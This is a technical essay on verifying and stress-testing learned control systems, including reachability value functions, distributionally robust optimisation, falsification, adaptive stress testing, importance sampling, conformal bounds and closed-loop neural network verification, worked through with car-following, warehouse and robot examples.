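Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, one behind the other. The leader may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. The follower needs one second to react and can rely on only 4 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the leader brakes fully and immediately, stopping in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The follower covers 20 metres while reacting and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of 20 + 50 − 25 = 45 metres. If the leader brakes later or less hard, the follower has more room, so a gap above 45 metres is safe against everything the leader is allowed to do.

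Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends this reasoning to any system with known equations of motion. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, describe it as a zero-sum game between a controller and a disturbance. The state *x* changes at a rate *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*), where *u* is the control and *d* the disturbance. A function *g*(*x*) gives the current safety margin and is zero or negative when the system is in the unsafe region. The value function is

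V(τ, *x*) = sup over *u*, inf over *d*, of the smallest *g* reached in the next τ seconds.

V is the smallest margin that will occur when the controller acts to maximise that margin and the disturbance acts to minimise it. From states with V ≤ 0, the disturbance can force a failure within τ seconds. States with V > 0 form the safe set. For the two cars, *g* is the gap between them, and at these speeds V is the current gap minus 45 metres, provided τ is long enough for both cars to stop.

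The value function satisfies the equation

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − *g* } = 0, with V(0, *x*) = *g*(*x*),

where H is the rate at which V changes along the motion when both players act optimally: H = maxᵤ min over *d* of ∇V · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*). The second term reflects the fact that the smallest future margin can't exceed the present one. The first says that where the worst moment still lies ahead, the value changes with the time remaining at exactly the rate H.

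The cars give a simple check. Once the follower has reacted, and as long as it is at least as fast as the leader, its worst-case final gap is V = *s* + *v*₁²/16 − *v*₂²/8, where *s* is the present gap, *v*₁ the leader's speed and *v*₂ the follower's. The gap changes at a rate *v*₁ − *v*₂. Full braking by the leader changes the second term at a rate −*v*₁, and full braking by the follower changes the third at a rate +*v*₂. These add up to zero, so V stays constant while both cars brake fully. If the leader brakes less, V rises, and if the follower brakes less, V falls. The gradient of V therefore also tells the controller what to do. (Control barrier functions can serve a similar purpose, but engineers first have to supply or learn a suitable function.)

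Few systems have a formula this simple. The classical method stores V at the points of a grid and works backwards in time, and the memory and computation it needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Givens and colleagues used 81 points per dimension for a collision-avoidance game between two aircraft. The game has three state variables (relative position and heading), so the grid had about 530,000 points. At the same resolution, four variables need 43 million points, five need 3.5 billion and six need 282 billion, or more than 2 terabytes for a single copy of V. A drone whose state includes position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate has thirteen variables. Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of dimensions by splitting a system into independent parts or choosing better coordinates. In the aircraft game, for example, three relative coordinates replace six absolute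 ones. Without such a simplification, exact solutions are feasible only for systems with a handful of state variables.

### Learned value functions and how to check them

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network. Training samples random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation above, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The memory needed depends on how complicated V is, not on grid resolution.

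The guarantee is lost because the equation now holds only approximately. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) warns that the learned function can deviate substantially from the true one. In *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024), Singh, Feng and Bansal found that accuracy falls as systems become more complex. They improved it by building the condition V(0, *x*) = *g*(*x*) into the network's structure, so the network didn't have to learn it.

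For safety, the direction of the error in the learned V matters more than its size, because a V that is too high makes the system treat unsafe states as safe, while one that is too low makes it treat some safe states as unsafe and intervene needlessly. Ordinary training penalises both errors equally. Givens and colleagues changed the penalty so that training pushes V below the true value by a small margin, and added another term to stop the network from classifying every state as unsafe. In the six-variable version of the aircraft game, DeepReach classified 1.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for the new method.

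They prove that an exact solution of their modified equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe. A trained network only approximates that solution, so the proof doesn't cover it. The simulations started from states that the grid solution had confirmed as safe, where a controller using the true value function would in principle avoid every collision. In the six-variable game, against an adversary using a learned worst-case strategy, the collision rate was 16% with no safety override, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with the new method. The new method reduced collisions, but its results are still far from a worst-case guarantee.

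Engineers therefore check the learned function separately, mostly by sampling. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses statistical methods to recover a set that is safe with a stated probability. Givens and colleagues applied the same kind of bound to the equation's error. They sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time, ranked the errors and took one slightly above the 99th percentile as the bound. With 99.9% confidence, the error is below that bound on 99% of the sampled domain. Enlarging the unsafe set to account for the bound gives some protection, but a proof would require the bound to hold everywhere.

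A stronger check proves the property for every state. Yang, Hu and Wei (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, alternate between training a network and formally verifying it, and use the counterexamples to correct it. They obtained verified value functions for all nine of their control tasks. Such a proof applies to the network itself, so it holds even though the network came from an approximate method.

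### How large the set should be

For a car, the size of the set comes from a physical limit, such as the hardest braking that the tyres and road allow. The radius of a Wasserstein ball has no direct physical meaning, so planners need another way to choose it.

Statistical theory offers a formula. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, if extreme values are sufficiently rare and there are enough independent records, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β when its radius is

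*r* = (log(*c*₁/β) / (*c*₂*N*))^(1/max(*m*, 2)).

Here *N* is the number of records, *m* is the number of uncertain quantities (the result for *m* = 2 is slightly different), and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants that depend on the distribution. With one uncertain quantity, halving the radius takes four times as much data. With many, it takes 2 to the power *m* times as much, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019). That is about a thousand times as much for ten products and a million times as much for twenty.

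The formula is too cautious, because its constants are larger than necessary and the computed cost can still be a valid upper bound when the true distribution lies outside the ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or a similar method, which means fitting the decision on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and keeping the radius that works best.

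Both approaches assume that future conditions will follow the same distribution as the records, so a large database of quiet years would produce a tiny radius just before a crisis. To cover such changes, Dai and colleagues recommend calibrating the radius on past periods of stress, as part of a six-step protocol:

1. Define the rules that no action may break, and the loss to be limited.
2. Identify the plausible kinds of shift, such as a surge in demand.
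3. Choose the type of ambiguity set: Wasserstein, divergence, moment or one built around particular events.
4. Calibrate its size on historical stress periods.
5. Tune the balance between caution and performance.
6. Link run-time triggers to violations of the robust bound.

They also want planners to report the ordinary and robust results together, so that managers and regulators can see what the caution costs. They don't work through a calibration, but the warehouse example can illustrate one. Suppose that the four demands in an earlier disruption were 90, 105, 115 and 150. Pairing them in order with 80, 100, 110 and 130 gives differences of 10, 5, 5 and 20, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is their average, 10. Increasing the radius from 5 to 10 raises the worst expected shortfall for a stock of 140 from 3.3 to 6. The average shortfall in the disruption itself would have been 2.5. The bound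 is higher because it covers every shift of that size, including ones that would hurt this stock level more. For the sixth step, the warehouse could raise an alarm whenever recent demand is more than 10 away from the original records.

This approach relies on historical data that include a suitable crisis. A new product has no past stress periods, and the next disruption may be larger than any on record. I still prefer it to a purely statistical radius for anything that must keep working during a disruption, because it at least uses evidence about disruptions.

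### The charge of over-conservatism

Worst-case design reduces everyday performance to prevent losses that may never occur. If both cars could brake equally hard, a gap of 20 metres would be enough, and a lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 20 metres per second would carry 2,880 cars an hour. Allowing for unequal brakes increases the gap to 45 metres, which halves the lane's capacity to 1,440 cars an hour.

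The warehouse shows how much the choice of method matters:

| Stock | Expected shortfall, recorded demands | Worst expected shortfall, radius 5 | Shortfall at the highest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 130 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 140 | 0 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If stocking a unit costs 0.4 times as much as being a unit short, minimising the average cost and distributionally robust optimisation with a radius of 5 both lead to a stock of 110. Robust optimisation leads to 160, since it considers only the highest demand. If stocking a unit costs only 0.1 times as much as being a unit short, minimising the average cost leads to 130, while both robust methods lead to 160. Distributionally robust optimisation thus adds stock beyond the average-cost solution when stock is cheap, but not when it is expensive. The radius controls how cautious the method is. At a radius of zero,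 it minimises the ordinary average cost. At 55, the ball includes the distribution in which demand is always 160, so the method becomes robust optimisation.

Defenders also argue that some caution improves ordinary performance, because it counteracts the optimizer's curse. Experiments partly support this. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) reports that the robust decision consistently outperformed the sample average on new data, especially when there were few records. In *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024), a large radius worked best with two or five samples per stage, but had no clear advantage with ten. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018), a radius of 0.02 gave the lowest cost with 20 samples, and both smaller and larger radii did worse. But in *Distributionally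 Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), the average cost on new data rose with the radius. Caution therefore seems to improve ordinary performance mainly when data are scarce, and the best amount varies from problem to problem. With plenty of data, one has to justify caution by the harm it prevents.

A less cautious method also gives a weaker guarantee. The 3.3 for a stock of 140 is an average, and on a day when demand reaches 160 the warehouse is still 20 units short. That may be acceptable for stock, where a good month makes up for a bad one, but not for collisions. A planner can use the probability of failure as the loss instead, and the same mathematics applies. Within the same ball of radius 5, the probability that demand reaches 140 can be as high as one third, although no recorded demand was that high. The worst distribution is now the one that moves the quarter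 of the probability at 130 up to 140, and a further twelfth from 110 to 140. When even a small probability of failure is unacceptable, the guarantee has to cover every condition in the set, as it does for the cars.

Better information is often the best way to reduce over-conservatism, because it shrinks the set without weakening the guarantee. If the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds instead of 1, the required gap falls from 45 metres to 29. If the leader also transmits its actual braking limit, and that limit is 4 metres per second squared, the gap falls to 4 metres.

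### The edge of the set

The guarantee covers only the cases in the set, however large the set is. If the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the follower needs a gap of 70 metres. With a gap of 45 metres, it hits the leader at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. The calculation behind the 45 metres was correct, but it covered only leaders that brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. It also assumed that the follower could brake at 4 metres per second squared. If a wet road reduces this to 3, the required gap rises to about 62 metres.

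Minimax design can make a system more fragile outside the stated set, because it optimizes only for cases inside it. A following vehicle that keeps exactly the required gap has no margin if any assumption is slightly wrong. Engineers who want a margin have to add it deliberately, as Givens and colleagues did with their modified equation. When they made the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed, collision rates stayed about the same until the mismatch was roughly as large as the margin, and then rose.

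## Generating worst cases and testing with them

Minimax design needs a model simple enough to optimise over, and few finished vehicles or warehouses have one. Engineers can still run these systems, on the road or in simulation, and look for conditions in which they fail. Dangerous failures are rare, so waiting for them to occur by chance takes a very long time. Worst-case generation finds them faster by steering the tests towards failure.

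### How far test driving goes

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the American rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a probability *F* of a death in any one mile, it completes *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *F*, *n* must be large enough that a fleet with rate *F* would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

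(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*).

With *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, this is −3.00 / (−1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate becomes that precise only after about 96 deaths.

Robotaxi fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. At that pace, they would have passed 275 million early in July.

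Those miles did include deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, at least two of them before July. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. If these deaths are excluded, the 95% upper confidence bound over 271.3 million miles is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human benchmark. Counting two deaths raises the bound to 2.3, and bringing it below the benchmark would then take about 578 million miles in total with no further deaths. The national benchmark includes deaths regardless of blame, so excluding blameless crashes favours Waymo. But it also counts each death only once, however many vehicles collide, so counting a death in a five-vehicle crash entirely against Waymo is too harsh.

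Crashes of all kinds are common enough to measure much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million Waymo miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%, so chance is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Deaths may not fall by the same proportion, because the mix of crashes may differ. Of the 186 crashes Waymo has reported in Los Angeles County this year, 82 happened while its car was stopped.

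The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo, for example, is now introducing a new vehicle better equipped for snow. Nobody can drive another 275 million miles before each new vehicle or software release, so engineers need tests that find failures faster.

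### Following the slope to a failure

A gradient attack uses the network's own derivatives. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a detector can miss a pedestrian if every pixel may change by at most ε. The attack computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel makes the error worse. It then moves every pixel a small step α in the harmful direction, trims any total change larger than ε, and repeats:

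*x* ← clip(*x* + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(*x*))).

Worst-case changes to an image can affect a detector far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the detector's score for "pedestrian" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel can change by at most ε, set to 2/255 of the brightness range. Changing every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255, or 0.78. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.008, so testing only with noise would reveal about a hundredth of the worst-case effect.

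For a weighted sum, the attack finds the exact worst case. In a real network, it can get stuck at an image that no small step makes worse, even though a much worse image exists elsewhere within the limits. Engineers therefore repeat the attack from several random starting points, which helps but doesn't guarantee finding the worst image.

Falsification applies a similar idea to a whole system over time, and it doesn't need derivatives. It replaces "pass" or "fail" with a margin that measures how close a run came to breaking the rule. A negative margin means the run broke the rule. Researchers call this margin "robustness", but it is different from the robustness of a classifier. For the rule "the gap always stays above zero", the margin is the smallest gap during the run. For "the robot eventually comes within 1 metre of the shelf", it is 1 metre minus the smallest distance reached. If a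 rule demands both, its margin is the smaller of the two.

The two cars in the minimax example both travel at 20 metres per second, and the follower reacts after one second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Suppose they start 40 metres apart, 5 metres less than the safe gap, and the search varies how hard the leader brakes. If the leader brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the cars stop 20 metres apart. At 6, they stop 3.3 metres apart. Both runs pass, but the margin shrinks as the leader brakes harder, so the search tries harder braking, and at 7 the follower hits the leader. Pass/fail results alone would not have shown which way to change the braking after the first two runs.

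Practical searches vary many quantities at once and use optimisers, such as simulated annealing, that need only the margin from each run, so the learned component can be a black box. These searches struggle when the margin doesn't shrink gradually before a failure. For example, if a camera loses the leader only when the low sun is directly behind the leader, the margin barely changes as the sun approaches that position and then collapses, so the optimiser has no slope to follow. Rules that mix units are also awkward, because a margin in metres can hide one in metres per second unless they are rescaled.

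### Looking for the likeliest failure

Falsification does not account for how likely each permitted condition is, so it may return a failure that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance.

The method treats the search as a decision process. At each time step, an imagined adversary chooses a disturbance *d* in the current state *s*, such as a gust or a missed detection, and the simulator moves to the next state. The adversary's reward for each choice is log *p*(*d* | *s*), which is lower for less likely disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the adversary also receives a large penalty, which is smaller the closer the system came to failing. Because the log probability of a sequence is the sum of the log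 probabilities of its steps, the failing run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure. The method uses reinforcement learning or tree search to search for that run.

Suppose the two cars are 48 metres apart, enough for the follower to stop safely if its detector works. The detector has a 2% chance of missing the leader in any half second, and each miss delays braking by half a second. When the leader brakes, it brakes firmly (5 metres per second squared) one time in 10 and fully (8 metres per second squared) one time in 1,000.

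| Leader's braking | Missed half-seconds | Final gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 3 m | no failure |
| Full | 1 | −7 m | 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 |
| Firm | 1 | 8 m | no failure |
| Firm | 2 | −2 m | 0.1 × 0.02² = 0.00004 |

A search for the worst outcome would select the collision under full braking, but the collision under firm braking with two misses is more likely. The table assumes that misses are independent. If the first miss had a 50% chance of being followed by a second, the probability of the firm-braking collision would rise to 0.001, 50 times that of the full-braking collision. The ranking is therefore only as accurate as the probabilities that engineers give the simulator.

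Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They searched simulated encounters for the most likely near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They didn't need access to the simulator's internal workings because they could steer a run by controlling the random-number generator. A later variant looks for failures that occur in only one of two systems, which helps check whether an update has introduced a new weakness.

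Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, note that the method works only for sequential decisions, not for a network that judges single images. The method also doesn't give the total probability of failure, since the most likely failure may be one of thousands that are almost as likely.

### Estimating how often failures happen

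The direct way to estimate a failure probability is to run many random simulations and count failures. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a standard error of 10% takes about a million runs, because it takes about 100 failures. Importance sampling needs fewer runs. It draws the conditions *z* from a distribution *Q* that favours trouble instead of the real distribution *P*, and then corrects for the bias with weights:

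estimated failure probability = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*(*z*ᵢ) · fail(*z*ᵢ), where *w*(*z*) = *P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*).

Here fail(*z*) is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a delivery vehicle meets ice in 1 stop of 1,000 and collides in some of those stops. An engineer simulates 500 icy stops and 500 dry ones, then weights each run by its condition's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency. The weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for an icy run and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for a dry one. If 200 icy runs and no dry runs end in a collision, the estimated collision rate is 200 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.0004 per stop. A thousand runs with ice at its real frequency would include about one icy stop, too few for a useful estimate.

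The weights can also let a single result change the estimate substantially. One dry collision would add 1.998/1,000, raising the estimate from 0.0004 to 0.0024. If *Q* leaves out a dangerous condition, the estimate will be too low, and nothing in the results will show it.

Durand and colleagues applied the technique to a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. Under their hazard analysis, the network may fail to detect the runway in at most 1 approach in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by ordinary sampling would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, but their real test images came from nine flights. They instead described each test by two numbers, the glide-slope angle and the distance to the runway, and specified how often each value occurs.

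The algorithm, Bayesian safety validation, runs the detector at a few points and fits a fast-to-evaluate statistical model of where it succeeds and fails. It uses this model to choose further test points and locate the boundary of the failure region, then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling. After 33 iterations, the estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. The network's average precision of 0.99 in locating runway corners on its validation images had not revealed this problem.

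Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped the algorithm early to show what an applicant might do when a component misses its target, such as use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. Their estimate is therefore an illustration, not a settled measurement of the detector. It also depends on the fitted model, which could miss a small failure region between the tested points, especially when the tests must also cover weather, time of day and the aircraft's roll angle.

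### Moving a whole distribution

For stress testing, planners often want a large and varied set of bad cases, and a way to make more as new data arrive. Cheng and colleagues train a network to supply them, in their work on worst-case generation in Wasserstein space. Their method moves each recorded sample *x* to a worse position *T*(*x*), while the decision model, with parameters θ, adapts to the moved samples. The objective is

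minimise over θ: the maximum over *T* of E[ℓ(θ, *T*(*x*)) − ‖*T*(*x*) − *x*‖²/(2γ)].

The first term rewards the adversary for increasing the loss, and the second penalizes it for the squared distance of each move. This penalty replaces a fixed radius for the ambiguity set. A larger γ weakens the penalty and lets the generated distribution move further from the recorded one.

One could solve the adversary's problem completely for every sample before each change to the model. But with a large γ, a sample may have several equally bad destinations, and every new sample needs a new search. Cheng and colleagues instead take small steps on both sides. If *v* is the current position of the sample that started at *x*, each round has three parts:

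1. **Ascent.** Move each sample to increase the objective: *v* ← *v* + η[∂ℓ/∂*v* − (*v* − *x*)/γ].
2. **Descent.** Adjust the model to reduce the average loss on the moved samples: θ ← θ − τ × (average of ∂ℓ/∂θ).
3. **Matching.** Train a second network, *T*_φ, to reproduce the moves by reducing the average of ‖*T*_φ(*x*) − *v*‖².

Cheng and colleagues analyse a version in which the ascent and descent steps both start from the previous round's values. They expect their theory to extend, with minor changes, to an alternating version in which the descent step uses the samples that have just moved.

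The warehouse records of 80, 100, 110 and 130 units make a small example. Let θ be a demand forecast, let the loss be half the squared error, and set γ = 0.5 and η = 0.5. The forecast starts at the average, 105. The record of 130 moves to 142.5, then to 148.75, and approaches 155, beyond which moving further would add more to the charge than to the loss. The four records end up at 55, 95, 115 and 155. Their average is still 105, so the forecast doesn't change. Every record follows the rule *T*(*x*) = 2*x* − 105, and a network that has learned this rule can move a new demand of 120 to 135 without another search. With γ = 1, the charge would always grow more slowly than the loss, and the records would move away without limit. The theory assumes that each sample has a single, finite worst position, which excludes such cases.

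Cheng and colleagues prove that their steps reach a stationary point to within any chosen tolerance, and halving the tolerance takes at most about four times as many steps. At a stationary point, the gradients are zero, so neither side gains from a very small move. A much worse distribution may still exist further away, so the loss at a stationary point isn't a guarantee. The proof also assumes unlimited data and doesn't cover the error of the second network.

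The first test was a regression problem with 200 points in two dimensions. With γ = 0.5, the method reached the same stationary point as the approach that solves the adversary's problem completely in each round, but used 751 gradient evaluations instead of 1,078.

They then tried two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, reduced each digit to 32 numbers and each photograph to 256, and the method moved samples in that compressed space instead of moving individual pixels. The search used 1,000 digits and 2,000 photographs. In both cases, the gradients shrank during training, and the second network produced recognisable changes in test images it had not seen. For the digits, these changes looked similar to those the search had found for the nearest training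 images.

This is good evidence that the algorithm converges and that the map can generalise, but weaker evidence about stress testing. The digits shown are the ones whose pixels changed most in each class, so they are not typical cases. Cheng and colleagues mention power grids and medical prediction as applications, but they did not test an operational system.

### Whether the failures are realistic

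The generated digits start to resemble another class, and the classifier's output changes with them. If a 4 now looks like a 9, "nine" is the right answer, but the loss still uses the old label and counts it as an error. A generated failure in a driving test can be false in the same way, for example if the generator erases a pedestrian and the test counts a missed detection.

Learned scenario generators train on recorded traffic, so their ordinary output resembles what road users do. A search then adjusts the generator's internal variables, or guides its sampling, to make a collision more likely. AdvSim (2021) starts with a recorded scene, changes other road users' paths within physical limits, and alters the lidar data to match. Cheng and colleagues' tutorial on distribution shift describes the aim as finding adverse but plausible conditions rather than arbitrary worst-case perturbations.

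Driving world models generate the sensor data itself, in response to the car's actions. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) produces video from several cameras at once, and Nvidia's Cosmos (2025) is a family of models for generating such video. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces both camera and lidar data. Although there is no formula for camera images, these systems let a test run the perception network and the planner together in scenes that nobody has filmed. But, as in the taxiing example, the results depend on how faithful the generated images are.

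A collision in such a scene may therefore come from a real weakness in the car or from a badly drawn cyclist. The scenario may also be physically impossible, or the collision may be unavoidable, as when a lorry appears 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Engineers can automatically check whether the speeds and accelerations are physically possible. They can also run the scenario with a planner that is given everyone's future movements. If that planner also crashes, the collision is little evidence of a weakness in the car under test. Checking the generated sensor data is harder. One method is to recreate a recorded drive in the generator and compare the network's outputs on the real and generated images.

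Testers should also rerun a random sample of the failures on a test track. If 6 of 10 happen again there, the true share of real failures could be from about 26% to 88% (at 95% confidence), so a handful of trials can't validate a generator. Durand and colleagues want any simulator used for certification to be validated with flight tests, and suggest flying the test points their algorithm selects.

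Test scenarios can be less realistic when the aim is only to find a fault than when it is to estimate a failure probability. If 99 of 100 generated failures are false but engineers can reproduce the other one on a track, that one is still worth fixing. In a probability estimate, false failures raise the result and missing failures lower it. Missing failures are the greater danger because a generator trained on ordinary traffic may never produce the conditions that cause them, which leaves engineers with nothing to investigate.

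### When the search finds nothing

If a gradient attack or a falsifier finds no failure, the engineer knows only that this search, with this budget, didn't find one. The tests can't be used to estimate the probability of failure either, because each test depends on earlier results, so together they are not a random sample of operating conditions. A sensible first step is to plant a known fault, such as the 40-metre gap above, and check that the search can find it.

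Random tests can support a claim about probability. Under the earlier perception contract, the network must never overstate the distance to a pedestrian by more than 3 metres. Suppose engineers make 99 independent test drives in conditions representative of normal use, record the largest overstatement in each, and find that the highest is 2.6 metres.

Conformal prediction uses the results of earlier drives to bound the result of the next one. If the next drive comes from the same conditions as the 99 earlier ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it exceeds the largest earlier result, 2.6 metres, is therefore at most 1 in 100. In general, with *n* drives and an accepted error rate δ, the bound is the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For δ = 5%, this is the 95th of the 99 results.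 The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the workings of the network.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 drives that the engineers might have made, and an unlucky set gives a bound that later drives exceed more often. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed, deals with this by adding a confidence level. It treats 2.6 metres as the solution to an optimisation problem, the smallest bound that holds in all *N* recorded drives. The probability that more than a fraction ε of future drives will break this bound is at most

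(1 − ε)ᴺ.

With ε = 3% and *N* = 99, this is 0.97⁹⁹, or about 4.9%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 3% of drives will exceed 2.6 metres. This is the mileage formula again, with drives in place of miles. Reducing the 3% to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 drives.

The approach also covers bounds with several adjustable numbers, provided the optimisation problem is convex. With *d* adjustable numbers, the probability is at most the sum of C(*N*, *i*) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 0 to *d* − 1, where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* drives from *N*. If the engineers use a bound of the form *a* + *b* × distance, and choose *a* and *b* to make it as tight as possible over the same 99 drives, the 3% becomes about 4.7%, because the second adjustable number lets the bound fit the recorded drives more closely.

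Both methods require the test drives to represent future ones. Consecutive frames aren't independent tests, so the example uses one number per drive. Suppose conditions change, but no event's probability shifts by more than 2 percentage points between testing and use. The 3% bound then weakens to 5%, still with 95% confidence. The engineers need evidence from outside the 99 drives for the 2-point limit.

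## Proving safety of the network in its control loop

A network can satisfy every property that engineers prove about it and still steer a machine into a wall, because the crash also depends on how the machine moves between one output and the next. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, use the example of a robot driving towards a wall. Once per control cycle, it chooses a speed *v* from its distance *p* to the wall. A simple formula takes the place of the network:

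*v* = 10 − 100/(*p* + 10).

With the distance *p* in metres and the speed *v* in metres per second, this formula always satisfies the open-loop property *v* ≤ *p*. If the robot chooses a new speed every second, the property is enough to keep it safe, because it can't travel more than *p* metres before it chooses again. If it chooses only every 1.5 seconds, the formula and the proven property stay the same, but a robot that starts 20 metres from the wall is 10 metres away after one cycle and 2.5 metres away after two, and it hits the wall in the third.

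A closed-loop proof needs a model of the dynamics, including how often the commands change. It also needs a set of starting states, because from some states a crash is unavoidable whatever the network does. Most methods also need a time horizon, because they follow the system forward one step at a time and can cover only a finite number of steps.

### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis repeats three steps:

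1. **Enclose the network's output.** For the current set of states, compute a range that contains every command the network could give. Verifiers usually do this by bound propagation, which carries ranges of values through the network layer by layer.
2. **Propagate the plant.** Using the equations of motion, compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach under those commands before the next update, including the states it passes through on the way.
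3. **Check and repeat.** If the set touches the unsafe region, stop. Otherwise, use the states at the end of the cycle as the new current set.

Suppose the robot starts between 20 and 30 metres from the wall and updates its speed every second. Its first speed is between 6.67 and 7.5 metres per second. A simple verifier subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance and the lowest speed from the longest, which gives a new range of 12.5 to 23.3 metres. This is wider than the true range of 13.3 to 22.5 metres because the verifier allows for a robot that is 20 metres away and moving at 7.5 metres per second, a speed the formula gives only at 30 metres.

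The next cycle starts from the enlarged range, so the error grows:

| Cycles completed | True distances | Enclosure, one piece | Enclosure, two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 30 m | 20 to 30 m | 20 to 30 m |
| 1 | 13.3 to 22.5 m | 12.5 to 23.3 m | 12.9 to 22.9 m |
| 2 | 7.6 to 15.6 m | 5.5 to 17.8 m | 6.4 to 16.5 m |
| 3 | 3.3 to 9.5 m | −0.9 to 14.2 m | 0.8 to 11.4 m |

After three cycles, the enclosure reaches the wall, although no real robot has come within 3 metres of it. Splitting the starting set at 25 metres and analysing each half separately removes this false alarm, because a narrower range of distances allows fewer impossible combinations. For a fourth cycle, eight equal pieces are too few and 16 are just enough. The number of pieces also rises steeply with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of a drone's 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces.

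It is often better to track how the command depends on the state. Here, the next distance is *p* − *v* = *p*²/(*p* + 10), and evaluating this expression gives the true range without any splitting. Real networks have no such simple formula, so many tools use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) combines such polynomials with automatic splitting to bound the outcomes of spacecraft guidance by neural networks.

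### What the tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares tools for this task on shared hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The tools are CORA from Munich, CROWN-Reach from Illinois, immrax from Georgia Tech, and JuliaReach, whose developers are in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark. The table shows selected results. A dash marks a benchmark missing from a tool's results.

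| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 cases proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | – | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | refuted, under 0.1 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | open | proved, 67 s | – | proved, 825 s |
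| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | open |
| Navigation, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | open |
| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 7.6 s |
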